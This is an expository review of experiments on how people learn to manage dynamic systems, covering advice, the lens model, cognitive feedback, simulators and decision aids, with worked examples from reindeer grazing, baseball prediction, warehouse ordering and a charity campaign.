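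People seem to have learned from the tips what to watch, but not how to act on it. Gonzalez and colleagues analysed which losses on each side distinguished victories from defeats, and found that winning depended partly on destroying the enemy's attack helicopters without losing many of the soldiers who carried anti-aircraft missiles. One tip was to use those soldiers against the helicopters. Students who read it based their predictions partly on how many helicopters they had destroyed, but did not consider how many of those soldiers they had lost in doing so.

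Other tips were too vague for a beginner to apply. One was to keep an "adequate" rapid reaction force at the air base, but it gave no number or other way to tell whether the force was large enough. The students lacked the experience an officer could use to judge this. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest tying the advice to particular situations and actions, and perhaps having an expert demonstrate it.

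In a firefighting simulation with 86 students, those who received written strategies also did no better than those who did not (D'Agostino, 2009, *An investigation of the role of cognitive style in dynamic decision making*). D'Agostino based the strategies partly on what the best performers in an earlier study had reported. The strategies were designed for people with a strong need for structure, but they did not help those people either.

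Part of the difficulty may be that real-time tasks leave people little attention to spare. *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* (2001) describes two studies in which people had to monitor a system and choose their actions at the same time, and some kinds of support made their performance worse. Students in the welfare simulation could take their time, and their rules were more closely tied to the choices they faced. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993) found that feedforward also helped in simulated software projects, though less than cognitive feedback did. These experiments differ in too many ways to show whether time pressure or vague advice made the difference.

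### Choosing between advisers

Managers often get conflicting advice from experts. In *Are advice adhered to?* (2009), Moxnes tested what happens when people receive both good and bad advice. Each participant took over a reindeer pasture as its only owner and set the herd size once a year for 15 years. The goal was to reach, as quickly as possible, the largest herd the pasture could support permanently.

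Reindeer depend on lichen in winter, and the previous owner had let them eat it down from 50 mm thick to 24.4 mm. Lichen grows fastest, by 5 mm a year, when it is 30 mm thick. Each animal eats enough to lower the average thickness by 0.004 mm a year, so the pasture can support 5 ÷ 0.004 = 1,250 animals. The current herd of 1,850 was eating 7.4 mm a year, more than the lichen could regrow at any thickness. The best plan was to remove every animal for a year, bring back 1,056 in the second year and reach 1,250 in the third.

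Participants who received advice heard from two experts. One, whom Moxnes calls the populist, recommended keeping 1,800 animals and watching what happened. The other correctly recommended cutting the herd to zero and then rebuilding it gradually. For some participants, this second expert was an activist who blamed weak regulation and the previous owner's greed. For others, it was a systems analyst who explained that lichen had declined because grazing exceeded growth, and that it could recover only if grazing fell below growth.

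People with no advice kept an average of 1,701 animals in the first year. Those who heard the activist kept 1,240, and those who heard the systems analyst kept 1,450. Only 8% of the people with advice followed the good advice exactly, and Moxnes estimates that neither expert influenced 56%. Some settled near 900 animals, halfway between the two recommendations. The next table gives the average thickness of the lichen in year 10, when the ideal was 30 mm.

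| Participants | No advice | Populist and activist | Populist and systems analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| New students of system dynamics | 12 mm | 27 mm | 17 mm |
| Military personnel | not tested | 22 mm | 13 mm |
| Students with 9 to 15 hours' teaching on stocks and flows | not tested | 25 mm | 23 mm |

Overall, people did significantly better with the activist's advice than with the systems analyst's, even though the activist gave no evidence about this pasture. Most of the difference came from people who had not studied stocks and flows. Those who had been taught something about them did almost as well with the analyst's advice as with the activist's, probably because they could follow the analyst's argument. The people without advice had taken part in earlier years and were all new students, so the top row gives the fairest estimate of the effect of advice.

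In Moxnes's explanation, people judge advice by the mental model they already have. Many assume that the amount of lichen depends directly on the current number of animals, so they expect a constant herd to keep the lichen constant. To them, the populist's advice sounds sensible and removing the whole herd sounds disastrous. The activist may have had an advantage because participants were new owners with no reason to defend the policy under attack. Moxnes warns that the same accusation could provoke resistance from managers who had made the earlier decisions themselves.

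The experiment could not show how well the good advice would have worked alone, because everyone who received advice heard both sides. Moxnes tested expert advice alone in *Challenges for sustainability* (2023), which also concerns renewable resources. It counteracted people's tendency to wait and see, and made their management more sustainable. Most of that benefit disappeared when people also heard misleading advice in favour of waiting.

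### When conditions change

A good rule can stop working when the system changes, even if people follow it faithfully. The 24 in the warehouse rule is the 12 units that the manager wants on the shelf plus the 12 that should be on order (three weeks of deliveries at 4 a week). If deliveries start to take five weeks, the rule still brings the total to 24, but 20 of those units are always on order, so stock settles at 4 instead of 12. If delivery still takes three weeks but customers start buying 6 units a week, stock settles at 2. At 7 units a week, the warehouse never clears its backlog.

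A manager who knows only the rule follows it as before, sees stock fall, and may not suspect that the 24 is wrong. Someone who knows how the 24 was calculated can recalculate it for a five-week delay as 12 + (5 × 4) = 32.

A demonstration has a similar limit, because the learner has seen good decisions only under the old conditions. Andersen and colleagues, Bois and Gonzalez all tested people on the same system they had trained them on, so their experiments could not reveal this weakness. Teaching people the reason for a rule should help them adjust the rule. One of Bois's groups received both his tutorial and the card, but he did not then change how the economy worked, so his experiment did not test this.

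## Feedback on how one's judgments fit the task

People who start with an explanation, a rule or a demonstration still need to find out whether they are using it well, and late results are a poor guide to that. Cognitive feedback is meant to help by showing them how the available information relates to the outcome, how they have been using that information, and how closely their use of it matches the actual relationship. The warehouse manager learns from outcome feedback only that stock is too high, but could also learn from cognitive feedback that goods on order matter as much as goods on the shelf, and that he or she has been ignoring them.

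### The lens model

Researchers usually measure this fit with the lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on perception in the 1940s. For example, someone might predict how many games each baseball team will win in a season, using one figure for the team's batting and another for its pitching. These figures are the cues, which are imperfect signs of the outcome, the number of games the team actually wins. The person sees the outcome only through the cues, as if through a lens. The predicted number of wins is the person's judgment.

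A researcher collects predictions for many teams and fits two formulas. One uses the cues to predict the actual wins, and the other uses the same cues to predict the person's predictions. Each formula gives every cue a weight. The lens model equation then splits the person's accuracy into parts:

achievement = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + remainder

Achievement is the correlation between the person's judgments and the true outcomes. It is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they show no such relation. Two master's theses from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, by Durbin (1991), in *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback*, and Krotow (1992), in *The Impact of Cognitive Feedback on the Performance of Intelligence Analysts*, define the three main terms:

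- *G* is the match between the person's weights and the true ones, measured as the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas.
- *Re* is the predictability of the task, or how closely the true outcomes follow the first formula. Some baseball teams have lucky seasons, so *Re* is below 1.
- *Rs* is the person's consistency, or how closely their judgments follow the second formula. It is low for someone who makes different predictions from the same figures on different days.

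The remainder covers agreement that the two formulas miss because they only add up weighted cues. For example, good pitching might help a team much more if its batting is also good, and the person might have noticed this. The remainder equals *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²), where *C* is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas, so it is zero when those errors are uncorrelated.

The next table assumes that there is no remainder and shows what happens when the same person improves in different ways.

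| | *G* | *Re* | *Rs* | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| More consistent | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Better weights | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Feedback to the person cannot change *Re*, so nobody can do better than 0.9 with these cues. Because the terms multiply, a low value for one limits the result even when the others are high. Someone who applies the wrong weights with perfect consistency reaches only 0.54.

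The size of *G* depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that batting has a true weight of 4 and pitching a weight of 3, and that all cues vary equally and independently of each other. A person who looks only at pitching has a *G* of 0.6, while a person who gives batting three times the weight of pitching has a *G* of 0.95. Someone who weights both cues correctly but also gives a weight of 5 to the size of the stadium, which has no bearing on wins, has a *G* of 0.71. Slightly wrong weights therefore lower *G* only a little, while ignoring an important cue or relying on a useless one lowers it a lot. Feedback may therefore be useful even if the person giving it doesn't know the exact weights.

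### When people see the right answer

Outcome feedback can fail even when it is immediate, as it often is in experiments on judgment. In *Negative Effects of Outcome-Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (1973), Hammond, Summers and Deane reported that people who had information about the task judged less accurately when they also saw the right answer after each case.

The equation suggests why. When *Re* is 0.9, the cues leave 19% of the variation in outcomes unexplained, so even someone with perfect weights will often be wrong. If they change their weights after each miss, they become less consistent. If their consistency (*Rs*) falls to 0.7, their achievement drops from 0.9 to 0.63, even if their weights remain right on average. Delay probably makes this worse, because the task will seem less predictable than it is to someone who pairs results with the wrong judgments.

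Even without chance variation, it can be hard to work out from the outcomes of separate cases how much each cue matters. Adelman (1981), in *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, compared cognitive and outcome feedback in three conditions, which differed in how well the wording of the task matched the actual relations between cues and outcome. When the wording gave no information about those relations, people achieved more with cognitive feedback than with outcome feedback, even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly.

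Outside the laboratory, people can usually tell something from a cue's name about how it relates to the outcome. Someone who sees "runs scored" already knows that more is better, so cognitive feedback adds less. Names can also mislead, as they did with Beckmann's cherry tree, and correct information about the task should then be especially valuable.

### Which part of the feedback helps

Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into three components in their 1989 review, *Effects of Cognitive Feedback on Performance*. The baseball predictor could receive any of them:

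- Task information describes the relations in the task. Batting has a weight of 4 and pitching a weight of 3, and together they predict wins fairly well.
- Information about one's own judging describes what the person has been doing. They have used only pitching, and their consistency is 0.7.
- Information about the fit compares the two. Their predictions have a correlation of 0.38 with actual wins, and the match between their weights and the true ones is 0.6.

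The review suggested that task information produced the improvements earlier researchers had found. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) tested this in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. They randomly assigned 133 undergraduates to five groups. The students predicted the number of wins for major league baseball teams, then returned a week later, received feedback and made the predictions again.

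| Feedback before the second session | Better than no feedback? | Better than task information alone? |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Task information | Yes | – |
| Own judging | No | No |
| Task information and own judging | Yes | No |
| Task information, own judging and fit | Yes | No |

The students who received feedback only on how they made their judgments did no better than those who received no feedback. One possible reason is that they could see how much weight they gave each cue, but not how much they should give it. Another is that feedback works less well as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self, as the results of the review *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996) suggest.

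Balzer and colleagues asked the students how understandable and helpful the feedback was, and the answers did not differ between the groups, even though the feedback's effects did. An organisation that chose feedback by asking people what they found useful could easily keep a kind that has no effect.

In a second experiment, with 323 undergraduates, Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994) kept the four kinds of feedback and varied how they presented each one (*Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*). Some students saw numbers and text while others saw graphs, and some received a fuller version than others. Task information was again necessary for improvement, and the presentation made little difference.

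How feedback is presented may matter more when a single number cannot describe a relation. In a study Hammond reported in 1971, people gained nothing from a correlation coefficient for a strongly curved relation, but they did better with a graph or a description in words. The relation between thickness and growth in Moxnes's lichen is also curved. The lichen grows fastest at a medium thickness, so the correlation could be close to zero even though thickness completely determines growth.

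The baseball experiments strongly support giving task information, but they leave some gaps. No group received information about the fit without the other two components, so its separate value is unknown. The students made their second set of predictions right after the feedback, while the weights were fresh in their minds, and they were judging an outcome they could not influence.

### Irrelevant cues and professional judges

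People can learn from task information what to ignore. Durbin tested whether cognitive feedback reduces the harm done by irrelevant cues, using one task with a highly predictable outcome and another with a less predictable one. People who received the feedback had higher achievement, and their judgments matched the task better and were more consistent. Durbin's adviser, Kishore Sengupta, later compared cognitive feedback with outcome feedback on the same problem in *Cognitive feedback in environments characterized by irrelevant information* (1995). People who received cognitive feedback were significantly better at identifying the irrelevant information, and their decisions were more accurate and more consistent.

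Irrelevant cues can influence even experienced people. Durbin describes a study by Gaeth and Shanteau (1984) in which agricultural students trained in soil judging assessed the texture of soil samples. Moisture has nothing to do with texture, but it influenced their judgments. Both a lecture and interactive training reduced this influence and made the students more accurate, and a follow-up found that the benefit lasted for a year. The training did not give students feedback on their individual judgments, but it shared one purpose of such feedback, which is to teach people which cues do not matter.

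Krotow had naval intelligence analysts work on a fictitious but realistic scenario. They were randomly given either outcome feedback, shown as their accuracy, or cognitive feedback, which included the weights behind their decisions and how consistent they had been. The analysts who got cognitive feedback made more accurate decisions, even though earlier research had found that military analysts tend to keep their first estimate and give more attention to evidence that supports it.

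Krotow and Sengupta compared cognitive feedback as a whole with outcome feedback, so their results cannot show which component made the difference. In the baseball task, information about one's own judging did not help. Krotow's result does not contradict this, because the analysts may also have learned about the task.

### A simulated software project

Researchers know much less about how people combine cues when their own decisions affect the outcome than when they don't, as in predicting how many games a baseball team will win. When the research company Humansystems reviewed the subject in *Cue integration in Dynamic Decision making*, it found so few studies that it had to draw largely on simpler tasks. Sengupta and Tarek Abdel-Hamid's experiment on software projects, *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, is therefore an important test of whether the benefits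 of this feedback carry over to tasks where decisions affect the outcome.

*Anchoring-and-Adjustment in Software Project Management* (Costello, 1992) explains the simulator, which models planning, staffing, coding and testing. One of its feedback loops starts with the manager's estimate of how much work each person can do in a day. If the estimate is too high, the manager employs too few people. A small team spends less time on communication and training, so its productivity rises towards the estimate, until the pressure makes people leave. If the estimate is too low, the manager employs too many people, who spend more time on communication and training, so their productivity falls towards the estimate.

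A wrong estimate can therefore make itself partly true, and progress reports may seem to confirm it. Costello had graduate students run two projects on this simulator, one with a low initial estimate of productivity and the other with a high one. The students got reports from the simulated staff before each new estimate, but the initial figure still biased their estimates and harmed the projects. Costello compares a manager to someone who steps closer to a target after each shot. The shooter will eventually hit the target if it stays still, but in a software project each new estimate can move it.

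Participants in Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid's experiment managed a set of simulated projects with one of three kinds of help, described in a passage that Bois quotes. The outcome feedback group received numerical reports on the main project variables. The cognitive feedback group received plots of how the relevant variables had changed over time, with a table summarising them. The feedforward group received an hour of training before the task. Hsiao and Richardson describe this training as decision rules and strategies.

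The cognitive feedback group performed best, followed by the feedforward group, while the outcome feedback group performed poorly. According to Hsiao and Richardson, people with outcome feedback alone tended to switch back and forth between decisions. This fits the idea that people who see only results keep reacting to them, and in the software project each reaction also disturbs the team. People with cognitive feedback spent longer on their decisions and looked up more information. Hsiao and Richardson list this experiment as one of the few in which practice did not improve performance.

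A related thesis from the same school, Goodwin's *Feedback in dynamic decision making* (1991), compared the same three kinds of help in the same simulator and also found that people with cognitive feedback did better than either of the other groups. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid supervised the thesis, and it may report some of the same data, so it adds little independent support.

The ranking is limited evidence about feedforward because the cognitive feedback stayed on the screen throughout, while the feedforward group had to remember an hour of training. The order might have been different if the rules had been on the screen and the plots in the training session. In the welfare simulation, where all the help came beforehand, simple rules worked better than training in causal loops. Hsiao and Richardson suggest two other reasons why the findings conflict: the software managers had more informative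 results to work with, and the welfare students' rules covered different situations and goals in more detail.

The cognitive feedback in the software project also differed from the kind in the baseball task. It consisted of plots and a summary table showing how the system had behaved. It included no weights and did not directly describe the manager's own way of judging or how well it fit the project. The experiment is best understood as a test of a loose form of task information, so its success is consistent with the baseball results. It leaves open whether managers would gain more from seeing their own weights next to the correct ones.

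The usefulness of results as feedback can depend on the period they cover. Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008), in *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system*, used a simulation based on a juggler who keeps several plates spinning on poles. People performed better when the feedback reflected only the most recent state of the system than when it was a cumulative score for the whole session. Late in a session, a cumulative score depends mostly on earlier decisions, so it barely changes when someone starts doing better or worse. In this task, though, the effect of neglecting a plate appears quickly. When effects take weeks, the most recent state also reflects old decisions, so showing only that state would help less.

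### Structure and rules in an oil market

Langley (1995), in *Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment*, separated feedback about a dynamic system's structure from feedback about what to do. Sixty-four postgraduate management students in London played one group of oil producers in a simulation developed with managers from Shell. They decided how much new capacity to approve in each of 25 years and tried to earn as much profit as possible. Each student completed six tasks over two weeks, with different patterns of demand and different strategies for the rival producers.

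One group received results only. A second group could click on any variable in a diagram of the feedback loops and read what tended to raise or lower it. A third could open screens that linked expected profit to a sensible increase in capacity and recommended amounts for different oil prices. A fourth had both kinds of help. Langley withdrew all help after the third task.

The three groups with help did significantly better over the first three tasks, and the group with decision rules had the best average in the first two. The group with structural help seemed to catch up afterwards. In the third and fourth tasks, 56% of its members earned more than a benchmark rule did, but by the sixth task this had fallen to 35%. By then the group given only results had improved so much that the four groups differed little.

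Students with access to the feedback screens made little use of them. In the first task, which took 80 minutes on average, they spent an average of seven minutes on the screens, and some never opened them. By the third task, the average had fallen to 1.4 minutes. A few minutes of reading was apparently enough to give them an early lead, but it may have been too little for them to learn relations they could use later without the screens. The students worked unsupervised and knew they would be marked on their written logs rather than their profits, so people with more at stake might have read more.

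### Giving people the weights

The most direct use of the lens model in a dynamic task had a weaker result. Richardson and Rohrbaugh (1990), whose decision rule Bois later tested, used Sterman's simulated investment economy and showed players the relevant cues on screen with the best weights for combining them. They expected these players to do better than players who saw only results, but the experiment did not fully support this. Bois reports that half of the participants improved and half did worse.

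Hsiao and Richardson, one of whom had run the original experiment, add that a simple weighted formula described the decisions of the players who improved. In lens model terms, the screen gave every player the information needed for a high *G*, but only some applied it consistently enough (a high *Rs*) to benefit. If so, task information alone is not enough, because players can see the right weights and still abandon them, as some of Bois's students abandoned the card.

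However, there is a simpler explanation. Even if the weights had no effect, some players would do better than others by chance. Good players in this game play consistently, so a simple formula will describe them more easily than bad players, whatever help they had. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure each player's consistency before showing them the weights, then check whether the consistent players gained more.

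### Comparing oneself with a benchmark

In *Exploration of Outcome Feedback for Dynamic Decision Making* (1999), Hsiao argued that earlier researchers had tested outcome feedback in an unfairly weak form. A weather forecaster who predicts rain and sees sunshine learns what the correct forecast would have been. A beer game player who sees a cost of $40 learns only the result of their own decisions, and can't tell whether that cost was excellent or terrible for that week or what the best decision would have been.

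Hsiao proposed an experiment that would supply both missing pieces, but the paper reports no results. Participants would play the retailer in a computerised beer game lasting 25 weeks, with the computer playing the other three positions. One group would see only their own results. A second would also see the results of a benchmark rule, presented as their best competitor, and a third would see the competitor's orders as well. The rule would account for goods on order. Hsiao expected both benchmark groups to perform better, learn more about the system and develop better decision rules than the first group.

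The proposal has practical appeal because, as Hsiao points out, real managers seldom receive cognitive feedback or good decision rules, but they sometimes find out what their competitors did and how it turned out. The most relevant evidence so far comes from Gonzalez's water plant study, in which people learned more from watching a skilled player's replay than from watching their own.

The warehouse example shows why the competitor's orders should matter more than the competitor's results. Suppose the manager who ignores goods on order can see the stock of a competitor who counts them. Their stocks are the same until week 5, so for four weeks the comparison looks reassuring. But their orders differ in week 1, when the first manager orders 7 units and the competitor orders 4. Seeing that order would give the first manager a reason to ask why before the surplus exists.

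Copying the competitor's orders could still leave the first manager with too much stock. By week 5, the first manager has 15 units on the shelf and 15 on order. The competitor has 12 on the shelf and 12 on order, and orders 4 more. If the first manager also orders 4 from then on, the stock on the shelf rises to 18 and stays there, 6 units above the target. Applied to the first manager's own position, the competitor's rule gives an order of 4 + 0.5 × (24 − 30) = 1. Feedback should therefore compare the manager's order with what the competitor's rule would give from the manager's current position, because the competitor's actual order reflects a different history.

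A player with this corrected benchmark would get a useful answer every week without waiting for results, but might simply copy it. Hsiao planned to test what participants had learned by asking them questions after the game. Telling learning from copying would require a round played without the benchmark, which Hsiao did not plan.

### Someone must already know the task

Task information has to come from someone who knows the task's true relations or can estimate them well. This is easy in a simulation, because the researcher wrote the equations. In baseball, the relations can be estimated from complete records, and every season adds a new set of teams. Hsiao's benchmark rule depends on Sterman's earlier analysis of the beer game.

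When outcomes are slow, there is rarely enough data to estimate how much weight each cue should get. An analyst needs many finished cases with both the cues and the outcomes on record, and a manager whose investments take ten years to mature has few of them. By the time enough cases have finished, conditions may have changed, so the estimated weights may be out of date. The records may also be one-sided, because nobody finds out how a rejected proposal would have turned out. The finished cases then include only proposals that someone already considered good.

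When outcomes are scarce, an expert's opinion or a model can supply the weights instead, but people will then learn any mistakes it contains. If the match between the supplied weights and the true ones is only 0.6, a person in the baseball example who learned the supplied weights perfectly and applied them with complete consistency would achieve 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.54, up from 0.38. Flawed task information can therefore still help someone who was inconsistent. But it could hurt a person who already had better weights, and their steadier judgments might also make them more confident.

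Information about a person's own judging is the only component that doesn't require outcomes. An analyst can use the cues and judgments alone to work out, the same day, how much weight the person gives each cue and how consistent their judgments are. This is therefore the easiest feedback to provide when results are years away, but in the baseball experiments it did not help people who had no task information to compare it with.

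## Displays and decision aids used during the task

The cognitive feedback that worked well in the simulated software projects stayed on the screen while people made their decisions. This made it a decision aid, meaning any display, calculation or recommendation available while a person decides. People don't have to remember the information an aid shows, but their good results may come from the aid rather than from anything they have learned.

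Suppose the warehouse manager, with 6 units on the shelf, gets a screen that also shows the 18 units on order, which were previously hidden. The screen keeps the records for the manager, who still makes the judgment and could learn from the display that goods in transit matter.

Another aid could project future stock. The manager types in an order of 7, and the screen shows stock reaching 12 in week 4 and 15 in week 5. With an order of 4, stock stays at 12. The manager can therefore see the surplus four weeks before it occurs. The aid calculates how stock accumulates, which people tend to get wrong. By comparing projections, the manager could learn how long an order takes to have an effect, but could also try numbers until the projection looks right.

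An aid that recommends an action would show only the order to place, which is 4. It makes the decision for the manager. The manager could try to work out the rule behind a series of recommendations, but would have little reason to.

To find out what a manager has learned, researchers have to remove the decision aid and observe the manager's next few decisions. Few of the experiments on decision aids did this.

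### Making hidden quantities visible

Players of Sterman's simulated investment economy could call up a graph of past results at any time, and Sterman considered their information complete. Richardson and Rohrbaugh thought the screen was too demanding for an ordinary player. Their version also showed the capacity that wears out each round and the shortfall, two of the three figures in the rule that Bois later printed on a card. In 2000, Edward Howie and colleagues put all this information on a single screen.

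Bois calls the results of Howie's experiment mixed, but reports that players scored better with the improved display. Howie and colleagues blamed much of the poor play on the original display, more than on any psychological limit. Their players still knew little about the economy's structure after the game, so the new display seems to have improved decisions more than understanding. Bois doesn't mention a later round in which these players went back to the old display.

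A good display also left most of the problem unsolved. All of Bois's groups used Howie's screen, but his students still typically did far worse than the rule on the card would have.

Graphs can reveal patterns that are hard to see in single numbers. In the sugar factory, a constant workforce of 900 makes output alternate between 6 and 12. This is an obvious zigzag on a graph, but someone reading one figure at a time may mistake it for chance. McGeorge and Burton (1989), in *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance in a dynamic systems task*, ran two experiments on a control task from Berry and Broadbent's research. In one, nobody had to think aloud, and participants who saw graphs controlled the system better than those who did not. In the other, everyone saw only numbers, and participants who explained their reasoning aloud did better.

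McGeorge and Burton suggest that graphs and thinking aloud both help people take in the available information more efficiently, so one can hide the benefit of the other. This would explain why thinking aloud had no effect in earlier experiments whose participants already had graphs. Some of McGeorge and Burton's participants began to put their knowledge into words after fairly few turns. Both gains appeared while people had the help, and neither experiment shows whether the gains would have lasted without it.

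A display of past results can also mislead. Hsiao and Richardson report Sanderson's argument that a record of earlier decisions and outcomes may keep people from learning the task's true structure, because the way the record pairs them may not reflect it. Her evidence was mixed, but the risk is clear when results are delayed. If deliveries arrive three weeks after orders, a table that lists each week's order beside that week's stock would pair results with the wrong orders. It would be more useful to list each order beside the delivery it produced.

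### Simulators that show their own structure

Some designers of business simulators also let the player see the underlying model. José Machuca and colleagues, who developed such "transparent-box" simulators, argued that hiding the model encourages trial and error. Größler, Maier and Milling (2000), in *Enhancing Learning Capabilities by Providing Transparency in Business Simulators*, describe a way to keep a transparent simulator easy to use. Beginners can start quickly with a simple interface, and can also open diagrams that trace the causes of their results. The player still has to work out what the diagrams imply for the next decision.

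The evidence for this approach is weaker than the argument for it. *Effects of structural transparency in system dynamics simulators on performance and understanding* (2015) reports an experiment in which players could explore the effects of single decisions before managing the system for a score. Some also saw diagrams linking the model's structure to its behaviour. The diagrams improved players' understanding but not their performance, and the paper concludes that exploring beforehand is the more useful strategy. The students in the welfare simulation who learned about feedback loops had the same difficulty turning an explanation of causes into a policy.

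Langley's oil market study comes closest to testing what happens after people lose a display or decision aid. In that study, the early advantage of the feedback-loop diagram had mostly disappeared by the last task.

### Calculating what will happen

A diagram can show that a higher price brings in more money per sale and reduces demand, but not which effect is larger at a given price. A simulation can calculate this. *The Role of Information Feedback in the Management Group Decision-Making Process* (Škraba, Kljajić and Kljajić Borštnar, 2007) tested how much the calculation helps decision-makers. In the study, 174 management students in Slovenia had 30 minutes to choose a price, a salary level, a marketing budget and a target inventory for a simulated firm's next twelve months.

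All the students had trained in simulation methods and saw a diagram of what affected what in the firm. A third of them worked out a plan on paper. Another third could test as many plans as they liked in the simulation. The rest had the simulation and could also see the plans that other members of their group had submitted after 8, 16 and 24 minutes. These plans appeared anonymously, with the group's averages. The score rewarded returns and penalized labour and inventory costs, and the best possible score was 1.5. The table shows the average scores at each submission.

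| Help | 8 minutes | 16 minutes | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | – | – | – | 0.40 |
| Diagram and simulation | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Diagram, simulation and others' plans | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

Of the 58 students who had only the diagram, 13 chose plans with a negative score, compared with one of the 58 who had only the simulation. With the simulation, students could see a plan's results in a few seconds instead of waiting a year, so they could correct a bad plan before committing to it.

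The benefit of seeing other people's plans is less certain. The group that could see them was already well ahead after 8 minutes, before anyone had seen another person's plan. After that, its average rose by 0.24, compared with 0.31 for students who had only the simulation. Škraba and colleagues suggest that students who expected to share their results were more motivated from the start, and these students did run more simulations in the first 8 minutes. If so, much of the advantage came from expecting to share rather than from the shared information. Separating the two effects would require a group that expected to share its plans but never saw anyone else's.

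Students with the simulation ran it about 50 times each. Someone who tries 50 plans and keeps the best can score well without understanding why it is the best. Škraba and colleagues did not have the students choose a plan without the simulation, either for a different firm or for the same firm under new conditions, so the experiment did not measure how much they learned. The simulation was also always right, because the same model calculated the final scores. A real company's model contains errors, and picking the plan with the best projected result may favour plans that look good because of those errors.

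People can also trust their own decisions too much when they have a tool for testing them. Jeffrey Kottemann, Fred Davis and William Remus found in 1994 that what-if tools, which calculate the result of any plan the user proposes, raised people's confidence without a matching gain in performance. One likely reason is that a what-if tool tests only the plans its user thinks of. The warehouse manager might compare orders of 7 and 9 units, reject 9, and feel sure of having checked the decision well without trying 4. When real results take months to arrive, little will correct that impression in the meantime. The finding covers decisions people made with the tool, not those they made after losing it.

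### Aids that compete for attention

An aid takes time to read, which matters little to a manager who has a week to place an order but can matter a great deal when the system keeps changing. *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*, by F. Javier Lerch and Donald Harter, divides real-time work into monitoring (following the main variables) and control (thinking of possible actions and choosing between them). Monitoring and control draw on the same limited attention.

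In two studies, Lerch and Harter tested whether people make better decisions when they have more attention to spare for monitoring, and whether feedback or advice about control helps them. Some support lowered performance, and they concluded that designers need a detailed understanding of how people think during the task. This conclusion is about the effects of support, not what people retain once it is removed. In Gonzalez's water plant task, detailed feedback also lowered performance early on, and it gave people no advantage on the second day, when they played without it.

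Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, show that an aid can help with one part of a job but harm overall performance. They had 62 students defend a simulated ship by watching aircraft on a radar screen, checking five features of each one to decide whether it was hostile, judging how soon a hostile aircraft would arrive, and firing missiles at it. In half of the four-minute scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds and the students answered questions about the mission while the aircraft kept moving.

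A third of the students had no aid. Another third had a timeline on which each aircraft was a bar moving towards a line marking the moment it would hit the ship. The rest had a table that automatically recorded every change in the aircraft. The aids seemed well suited to interruptions, since the timeline showed what was urgent and the table showed what the student had missed. In earlier research, both had improved people's awareness of the situation.

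After an interruption, students took 2.1 seconds to make their first move without an aid, 3.0 seconds with the timeline and 2.6 seconds with the table. Students with the timeline also destroyed hostile aircraft significantly later, when the aircraft were closer to hitting the ship. Students with the table tended to do so too, but this difference could be due to chance. The aids weakened the defence about as much in scenarios without an interruption.

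The students hardly used the aids. In the 40 seconds after an interruption, they spent about 7% of the time looking at the timeline and 5% looking at the table. They looked mainly at the centre of the radar, while students without an aid also watched its edges and moved their eyes around the screen more. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that a high workload narrowed the students' attention, and students with the table did report more mental load and time pressure. The layout may also have contributed, because the aids took up the right-hand side of the screen.

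The aids' disadvantage did not shrink noticeably during the two-hour session, although trained operators with weeks of practice might use them better. Both aids stayed on the screen throughout, so Hodgetts and colleagues did not test how students performed without them afterwards. For such screens, an aid that removes work seems safer than one that adds something to read. Some researchers have similarly tried reducing what the beer game displays.

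### Correcting the user's own model

An aid that works out the answer for its user can improve decisions without changing the user's mental model. In *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems* (2006), a working paper that preceded their 2009 article, Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues tested an aid meant to change that model. They then removed the aid, which most researchers in this area do not do.

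MBA students played the manager of a charity with 200,000 past donors. Writing to a donor cost $2 and a gift brought in $20, so it paid to write to anyone with more than a 10% chance of giving. That chance rose with a donor's attractiveness, which ran from 0 to 100:

attractiveness = 20 − 20 × time since last gift + 40 × number of gifts + 10 × size of gifts + 30 × age

Each of the four features ranged from 0 to 1. The students knew the direction of each feature's effect but not its weight. With these numbers, the 10% chance corresponds to an attractiveness of about 56.

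The students rated the same 20 donors ten times. After each round, the aid fitted a formula to each student's ratings, as in the lens model, to find the weight the student had given each feature. It then applied those weights to the whole database and predicted how much money the campaign would raise. One group saw only this prediction. A second group also saw the most that anyone could raise. A third saw the prediction with corrections, such as a message that they were greatly overestimating the importance of the number of gifts. A fourth saw all three.

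After the ten rounds, the students rated the same donors again for a campaign that counted towards their pay. They then rated 20 new donors without the aid. The table shows how much the two campaigns raised on average, out of a possible total of about $100,000.

| Feedback in addition to the prediction | People | Same donors | New donors, no aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | $76,328 | $61,583 |
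| Best possible result | 18 | $77,860 | $62,301 |
| Corrections | 20 | $84,226 | $62,778 |
| Best possible result and corrections | 18 | $85,118 | $76,402 |

In the first campaign, with familiar donors, students who saw only corrections did almost as well as those who also saw the best possible result. Without the aid, students who had seen only corrections did barely better than those who had seen neither kind of feedback, while those who had seen both kept a lead of nearly $15,000. Showing the best possible result would have seemed to add almost nothing if only the first campaign had been measured.

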